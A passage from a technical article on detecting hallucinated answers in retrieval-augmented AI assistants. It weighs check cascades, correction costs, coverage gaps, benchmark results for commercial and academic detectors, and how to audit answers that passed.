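| Costly check on everything | All | 450 | 950 | 32% | $170 |
| Confirm flags below 0.7 | 875 | 360 | 48 | 88% | $23 |
| Confirm flags below 0.9 | 2,375 | 428 | 190 | 69% | $49 |
| Flag below 0.5, escalate 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,885 | 458 | 361 | 56% | $41 |

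Using the expensive check to recheck answers that the cheap check scores below 0.7 removes 90% of the false alarms, but it also lets through 40 bad answers that the cheap check had caught. The operator can make up for this loss by raising the cheap check's threshold, because the expensive check will clear most of the extra false alarms. With a threshold of 0.9, the two checks together catch more bad answers than the cheap check alone at 0.7 and raise fewer than half as many false alarms.

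Escalating the middle-scoring answers catches 30 more than that, with 171 more false alarms. The whole difference comes from answers scoring below 0.5, which are flagged without the expensive check that could have cleared them.

The weak assumption here is that the two checks make errors independently. Detectors tend to make mistakes on the same answers. Both may flag a good answer that draws an inference, and both will usually catch a plainly wrong date. Among answers flagged for scoring below 0.7, if the costly check wrongly confirmed 40% of the false alarms instead of 10%, 190 would remain instead of 48. Recall would probably be higher than the product of the two checks' recall rates, and if those rates are right, it must lie between 70% and 80% however the errors are correlated. Correlated errors also reduce the advantage of escalating only the middle scores, because the costly check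 would then confirm nearly all the obvious catches anyway. An operator can measure these effects by running both checks on the same labelled answers.

### Cascades in use

HaluGate's second model is a confirming stage of this kind. vLLM first tried using a single model to both find errors and classify them by type, but its F1 was only 21.7%. At 18 ms per span, and with one span in 8.75% of answers, the second model adds an average of 1.6 ms per answer.

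The detector misses nearly half of the hallucinations, so even a filter that removed every false alarm and kept every correct detection would raise F1 only from 59% to about 69%. vLLM publishes no measured F1 for the two models together.

Checks that need little computation can also settle some claims on their own. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' claims about molecules and materials against scientific databases. The software resolved each claim with the least computationally demanding method that could decide it. Simple syntax rules settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, database lookups of formulas and crystal structures settled 48.7%, and tables of measured or computed properties settled the remaining 10.4%. The most demanding method, a quantum-mechanical calculation, was never needed.

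An operator could check figures, dates and product codes by searching the source for the exact string before calling a model. A missing number is a useful warning, but finding the string doesn't prove the claim, because a number such as "30" might belong to a different clause.

Polat and colleagues also tried the reverse of confirmation, in which a second detector looks for errors among the claims the first one passed. The second detector sampled eight answers and flagged a claim when they disagreed. For formation energies (a measure of a compound's stability), recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but the final answers got no more accurate. For Claude Sonnet 5, the new stage flagged 94% of all values and 94% of the correct ones, so its flags were practically useless for telling correct values from wrong ones. Higher recall from a stage that adds flags shouldn't count as an improvement until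 its false-alarm rate is known.

### The cost of acting on a flag

Regenerating a flagged answer is cheap for the assistant. Rewriting all 875 flagged answers with gpt-6-sol costs about $17.50 a day, plus a second check and at least eight more seconds for those users. The harder matter is whether the new answers are better. Polat and colleagues give a formula for the error rate after correction:

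e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ.

Here e₀ is the original error rate, r_d is the share of errors detected, and r_p is the share of those that regeneration repairs. The last term counts good answers that regeneration spoils, where φ is the share of good answers flagged by mistake and ρ is the share of those that come back wrong. At the assistant's 5% error rate, 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate, unsupported answers fall from 500 to about 204 a day if regeneration repairs 80% of flagged errors and spoils 5% of flagged good answers. The remaining unsupported answers are 100 missed errors, 80 that were flagged but not repaired, and about 24 good answers that regeneration spoiled.

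Repair depends on the information the model receives. When the software in the chemistry study inserted the correct value from a database, the model fixed 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. When the sampling detector flagged a claim without supplying a value, only 46% of the regenerated claims were correct. The assistant's model has an advantage over that second case because it already has its source, but sending it the flagged words and the relevant passage is an inexpensive precaution. At a 46% repair rate, about 340 bad answers would remain.

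False alarms lowered accuracy in a test on physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had answered every question correctly, but after correction their scores fell to 97.1% and 94.3%. Every answer that became wrong had been mistakenly flagged, and updating an outdated reference value eliminated these errors.

In the same study's rough comparison, across four models and 528 prompts, retrieving a reference value only after a failed check and then regenerating the answer took about 1.75 times as many generation calls as plain answering. Generating eight answers and choosing the best took about 8 times as many. For molecular formulas, correcting only flagged answers cut the error rate from 22% to 4%, with 3.2 times fewer retrievals than looking up facts for every prompt. Nearly all of that gain came from two open-weight models, since the other two made few such errors. For formation energies,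 choosing among eight answers did slightly better than correcting flagged ones, with an error rate of 21% against 24%.

Neither multiple applies directly to the assistant. A factor of 1.75 means three extra generations for every four prompts, whereas regenerating 8.75% of answers once gives a factor of 1.09. Cost also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calls. With the source in the cache, eight answers from gpt-6-sol would cost about 3.2 times as much as one, because the full price of reading the source applies only once.

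Human review costs far more than any of this. AWS charges $0.21 per completed task in its model-evaluation service, but the operator supplies the reviewers. Reviewing 875 flagged answers a day at ten minutes each takes 146 hours, or $4,400 at an assumed $30 an hour. Checking the flags with gpt-6-sol first leaves about 408 for human review and saves roughly $2,300 of reviewers' time a day for $15 of computing. Highlighting the suspect words should save more, since a reviewer can go straight to the disputed claim.

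Blocking good answers can also cost more than running the checks. The next table shows what each of the five designs costs if the system blocks flagged answers. The totals include the price of the checks and use the earlier invented costs of $1 for a false alarm and $2 or $100 for a miss.

| Design | IT assistant, per day | Drug-dose assistant, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone, flag below 0.7 | $680 | $10,480 |
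| Costly check on everything | $1,220 | $6,120 |
| Confirm flags below 0.7 | $350 | $14,070 |
| Confirm flags below 0.9 | $380 | $7,490 |
| Flag below 0.5, escalate 0.5 to 0.9 | $490 | $4,650 |

The IT assistant does best when a second check confirms each flag, while the drug-dose assistant does worst with that design at the looser threshold. Token prices don't determine the best design for either assistant. Checking every drug-dose answer with gpt-6-astra would cost $680 a day more than with gpt-6-sol, but catching seven more bad answers at the same false-alarm rate would cover the difference.

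## What still reaches users

In production, some unsupported answers reach users without a usable check, although the designs above all rely on the check processing every answer sent to it. The detector also misses some of the unsupported answers it does check.

Suppose that the assistant's gate wrongly skips 4% of the bad answers, and that checks on another 5% time out and the software delivers those answers anyway. Suppose also that for 10% of the remaining bad answers, the evidence lies beyond the part of the source that the detector can read, and that the detector catches 80% of the rest.

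| Stage | Assumed loss | Bad answers arriving | Bad answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate skips the check | 4% | 500 | 20 |
| Check times out, answer delivered | 5% | 480 | 24 |
| Evidence beyond the source limit | 10% | 456 | 46 |
| Detector misses the error | 20% | 410 | 82 |
| Total | | | 172 |

Based on recall alone, 100 bad answers would reach users. The estimate rises to 172 because the check as a whole catches only 66% of bad answers (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). Just over half of those 172 never had a usable check.

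In the third row, every answer with an overlong source counts as passed. This happens when the service rejects the input and the application delivers the answer anyway. A detector that reads a truncated source might instead flag these answers, along with many good ones.

### Which repair helps most

The next table changes one thing at a time. It assumes that good and bad answers go unchecked at the same rates. It also assumes that the check flags 5% of the good answers it processes, except in the last row, where the strictest of the three hypothetical thresholds from earlier flags 20%.

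| Change | Bad answers reaching users | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 0 |
| Gate skips nothing that needs a check | 158 | 16 |
| No timeouts | 154 | 21 |
| Detector reads every source in full | 135 | 43 |
| All three of these | 100 | 85 |
| Better detector, recall 90% | 131 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold, recall 95% | 110 | 1,170 |

Of the three gaps in coverage, the source limit matters most. Removing it helps as much as raising the detector's recall from 80% to 89%. The stricter threshold stops more bad answers than any other single change, but it raises 19 false alarms for each extra catch, compared with about 1.2 for closing a gap in coverage. Under the costs given earlier, an IT assistant that blocks flagged answers should close the gaps and keep its current threshold, while the drug-dose assistant should also adopt the stricter threshold.

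In practice the losses overlap, because long sources cause timeouts as well as exceeding the detector's input limit. If every timeout occurred on an answer whose sources were too long, 154 bad answers would reach users instead of 172. Fixing only the timeouts would then catch no more bad answers, since the detector still couldn't read those sources. If a gateway lets streamed answers through unmoderated, none of these fixes helps an assistant that streams.

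### Tests of checks on the market

The assumed recall of 80% may be too high for some commercial checks. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports results for seven tools on PlaceboBench (2026), a set of 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from European Medicines Agency documents, and people marked the unsupported passages in the 483 answers. Depending on the model, between 24% and 65% of answers contained at least one such passage.

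Six of the tools classified between 53.6% and 62.3% of the answers correctly, with Vectara's detector lowest and AWS's check highest. RAGAS, an open-source judge running here on GPT-5.2, was one or two answers behind AWS, followed by Microsoft, Google Cloud and the open-source MiniCheck. About 45% of the answers should have been flagged, so passing every answer would score about 55%, slightly better than Vectara's detector and seven points worse than AWS's check.

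Accuracy doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms. If AWS's check caught 80% of the bad answers, its accuracy of 62.3% means it also flagged about 52% of the good ones. At that rate, the assistant would withhold nearly 5,000 good answers a day.

The seventh tool scored 94.4%, or about 27 errors in 483 answers. Blue Guardrails sells the tool and also made the benchmark. The score is better than human labellers achieved on TRIVIA+, the long-source benchmark described earlier, where two people who agreed were right 89% of the time. PlaceboBench may have cleaner labels. The tool and the labels may also share conventions about borderline claims that the other six tools' developers had no reason to adopt.

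The company chose the thresholds for Vectara, RAGAS and AWS on the same answers it then scored. Tuning on test data usually inflates a tool's score, but the company tuned for F1 and its headline figure is accuracy. When 45% of answers are bad, a detector with no skill gets its best F1 (62%) by flagging everything, which gives an accuracy of 45%. Tuning for F1 therefore pushes a weak detector towards flagging too many answers, and these three tools might have been more accurate at other thresholds. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a cleaner procedure, in which the threshold was set on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and kept fixed for the 2,700 test answers.

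Microsoft's check ran on only 294 of the answers, because the sources for the other 189 exceeded its 55,000-character limit. Excluding those answers is reasonable in a test of the detector, but an operator with the same documents would have no check on 39% of its answers unless it split the sources. If 39% replaced the 10% in the loss calculation, about 278 bad answers a day would reach the assistant's users.

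The gap was wider when the tools had to locate the unsupported text. Microsoft, Google Cloud and MiniCheck had F1 scores of 22% to 24%, compared with 92.3% for the company's own tool. MiniCheck marks whole sentences, but the annotators marked exact passages, so its score depends partly on what counted as a match.

Other tests of commercial tools disagree with each other just as much. *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, a test by another vendor, Shelf, reports a recall of 35% and a precision of 73% for Microsoft's check. The bad answers in that test were "permuted", and if some of them were true statements from the same source that answered a different question, the check correctly passed them. Ermut, in *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, tested W&B Weave and Arize Phoenix on 100 factual answers, half of them hallucinated, and measured accuracies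 of 91% and 90% respectively.

### Academic tests

Academic comparisons cover more datasets, though they aren't always independent either. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* has ten authors, nine of whom did the work at Vectara. Its results are unflattering to Vectara's own detector, which makes them easier to believe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of good answers passed, so a detector that flags everything or passes everything scores 50%. Each detector checked whole summaries.

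| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

FaithBench is hard by design because it uses articles whose summaries existing detectors often disagreed about. The selection used Vectara's detector and GPT-4o, which may have lowered their scores. It didn't use MiniCheck, which still scored more than 20 points lower on FaithBench than on the other datasets.

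The same team's FaithJudge method raised o3-mini-high to 84% on FaithBench by showing it nine other human-labelled summaries of the same article. With this method, the model still passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. The assistant couldn't use this method for a new question, because nobody has labelled nine earlier answers to it.

MiniCheck's measured accuracy varies greatly with the test. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that MiniCheck's 7B version had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on average across a benchmark and 84.0% on RAGTruth. On PlaceboBench, MiniCheck was one of the six tools that judged at most 62.3% of answers correctly.

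### Why results differ between datasets

Much of the difference comes from how the errors arose. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on each dataset, it reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose errors models were prompted to make. On errors that models made unprompted, its F1 was 0.67 for RAGTruth's question-answering task and 0.66 for TRIVIA+. The unprompted errors are harder to detect because they lie among the good answers in a plot of the answers' numerical representations, while the prompted ones form a separate group.

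Detection also got worse with longer sources on TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.73 with sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 with sources over 5,000, while an LLM judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. RAGTruth's question-answering sources are too short to show this drop, but 39% of the PlaceboBench answers have sources above 55,000 characters. Long sources are a likely reason why tools that do well elsewhere do badly on PlaceboBench, although no one has tested this by shortening the sources.

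The share of bad answers also changes scores such as F1, even when the detector is equally good. *SIRIN* (2026) reports results separately for RAGTruth's three tasks. As an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 60% on question answering and 86% on writing text from business data. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of bad answers, was slightly higher on question answering (0.888 against 0.868).

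One encoder in that comparison had an AUROC of 0.49 on the business-data task, no better than guessing, but an F1 of 78%. A detector that flags everything would get the same F1 if about 64% of the answers were bad. The figures from Chen and colleagues imply that only about 18% are bad in RAGTruth's question-answering test, where flagging everything would give an F1 of about 31%. GPT-5.4-mini's 60% on question answering is therefore much better than it looks, and its 86% on business data is less impressive.

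The assistant's 5% prevalence is lower than in any of these tests. On TRIVIA+, the LLM judge had 82% recall and 60% precision, which together with its accuracy imply a false-alarm rate of about 29%. On the assistant's traffic, that judge would raise 410 correct flags and about 2,750 false alarms a day, lowering its precision to 13%.

That judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. A newer model could do better, but being newer isn't enough by itself. On RAGTruth question answering, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60%, no better than the older Claude's 62%, though the two tests used different prompts. In *SIRIN*, further training raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than most commercial judges, from 44% to 71% on the same task.

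Definitions account for some of the remaining differences. FaithBench has a "benign" label for additions that are true but missing from the article. FaithJudge passed 50 of 84 such summaries. Its recall is 81% if only unwanted errors count as bad and 74% if benign additions count too. An operator comparing two published figures should check what each counts as an error before comparing the detectors.

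### Errors that pass with a good score

About 82 of the assistant's 172 bad answers reach users because the detector checks them but scores them too high. Whether a stricter threshold would catch them depends on why they scored too high.

**Small changes to a number, unit or name** can get past a grounding check. For example, a contract may allow 30 days' notice while the answer says 30 months. Nearly every word still matches, so the error barely changes a score for the whole answer. Sinha calls this the "semantic illusion" of similarity measures, in which a plausible error stays close to the source in meaning. A stricter threshold can catch some of these errors, but in long answers it works only if the detector scores each claim or token.

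The string search described earlier suits these errors better. The reference software in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* extends it by accepting approximate matches and checking that related figures add up. Approximate matching helps when a source says "Acme Ltd" and the answer says "Acme Limited", but it could wrongly accept 4.5% in place of 4.6%. Value matching also misses invented claims that contain no figure or name, and Rathmayr and colleagues note that surface checks miss paraphrased fabrications.

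Guardrails AI sorts the 693 samples in its benchmark by type of error. The most common error, at about 35%, is naming the wrong person or thing. Another 28% give the wrong action or relation, and 23% give the wrong circumstance, such as a time or place. In the other 14%, a word such as "it" refers to the wrong thing. These proportions come from one test set, and live traffic may be quite different.

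**Claims joined from separate passages.** In the software contract, Schedule 2 provides support at all hours only to Premium customers. Suppose another clause prices the Basic plan at $20 a month. The claim "The Basic plan costs $20 a month and includes support at all hours" would then be false, but a detector that reads one chunk at a time may find strong support for both halves because each comes from a real passage.

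A stricter threshold seldom helps with these errors, because the score is high for the wrong reason. The detector has to read the relevant passages together and reason about them. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that small language models begin to fail as judges when the source and answer are long and involve layers of reasoning. It uses larger models to monitor RAG applications in production.

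**Inferences that look reasonable** can still reach users. For example, a leaflet lists no interaction between two drugs, and the answer concludes that they are safe together. The model may also add a step that a good answer would normally include. According to AI-Radar, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hallucination rate on PlaceboBench and tended to invent clinical protocols or tests, probably to make its answers more complete.

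A stricter threshold catches unsound inferences most readily, because inferences usually get middling scores. Sound inferences get middling scores too, so they account for many of the extra false alarms. An operator could reasonably treat every inference about drug doses as unsupported and accept the refusals, but the same rule would block a lot of useful help with office IT questions.

**Answers faithful to a wrong or outdated source** still reach users. If last year's price list is in the document store, an answer that quotes it correctly should get a high groundedness score. The check is working as designed, so only a threshold that flags every answer would catch the outdated one. Chen and colleagues list this among the limits of their benchmark, which tests whether an answer is consistent with its source and assumes the source is accurate.

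These answers aren't among the assistant's 500 unsupported ones, so they add to the 172. If 1% of its 9,500 supported answers relied on an outdated document, users would receive up to 95 more wrong answers a day, and fixing the gate, the timeouts and the detector would stop none of them. The operator can instead remove superseded versions from the document store, give documents an expiry date, and show the source's date beside the answer. The concise sources that OpenAI recommends are also easier to keep current.

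### Auditing the answers that passed

Reviewers who read only flagged answers can't see the errors the check misses. With the assumed losses, the assistant's check raises about 718 flags a day, and reading all of them would show that 46% of the flags are correct. To learn about the 172 misses, the operator has to sample the answers that passed.

The log should record why each answer passed, because the groups are so different:

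| Why the answer passed | Answers a day | Bad answers | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate wrongly skipped the check | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Check timed out | 480 | 24 | 5% |
| Source too long | 912 | 46 | 5% |
| Score was good enough | 7,490 | 82 | 1.1% |

The operator can count timeouts and overlong sources without any labelling. If those answers are about as likely to be bad as the rest of the traffic, multiplying their count by the overall prevalence of bad answers gives a first estimate of the misses among them. Long answers tend to be worse than average, and a small sample is enough to check whether these are. Most of the labelling effort should go to the last group, where misses are rare and the operator can't find them from the log. Skipped requests also need some labels, because the operator can't tell from the log whether the gate skipped a question by mistake or correctly skipped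 a poem.

Rare errors make a clean audit easy to over-read. If a share p of passed answers is bad, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of answers are bad, an audit of 300 answers has a 4.9% chance of finding none of them. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 answers therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1% at the usual 95% level. When an audit of n answers finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. The assistant delivers about 9,280 answers a day in this calculation, so a 1% error rate would mean 93 bad answers a day.

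*EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) reports an audit of 300 randomly chosen answers from a small question-answering system of the same name. The system copies a sentence from a retrieved passage when it can. Otherwise it has a 205-million-parameter model write the answer, or refuses. Two annotators checked the answers for unsupported claims, invented names, wrong numbers or dates, invented citations and distorted meaning, and found none. Nahal cautions against reading this as zero error in general, and notes that the questions closely matched the documents.

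The result is even weaker evidence about answers that a model writes. About 85% of the system's answers were copied text, which is almost certain to be supported by the passage it came from. The model wrote only about 7.5%, so a sample of 300 would contain 22 or 23 model-written answers. With no errors in so few, the true error rate for these answers could still be as high as one in eight.

Copied text can also be fully grounded but useless. In one of the paper's failures, the system retrieved an unrelated passage when asked who invented backpropagation. None of the audit's five categories covers an answer that is faithful to the wrong passage.

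The paper's agreement figure is also puzzling. The paper reports a kappa of 0.81 between the annotators, but kappa would be undefined if both had marked all 300 answers as clean, because chance agreement would already be 100%. A value that high is possible only if both marked some of the same answers as faulty. Nahal doesn't explain the figure, but the annotators may have settled those cases afterwards, or it may come from a different set of labels.

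An audit that does find errors also gives a wide range. Six bad answers in a random sample of 300 delivered by the assistant would suggest a rate of 2%, or 186 a day, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 400 a day. That is enough to show that the true figure isn't ten a day, but not whether last month's repair worked. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no errors, or 500 hours of reading at ten minutes each.

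These calculations assume that auditors notice every error they read. If they notice only 70%, then after finding no errors in a sample of 300, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, rather than 1%. The operator can measure the share of errors auditors notice by altering a number or a name in a few sampled answers, without telling them which ones, and counting how many changes they find.
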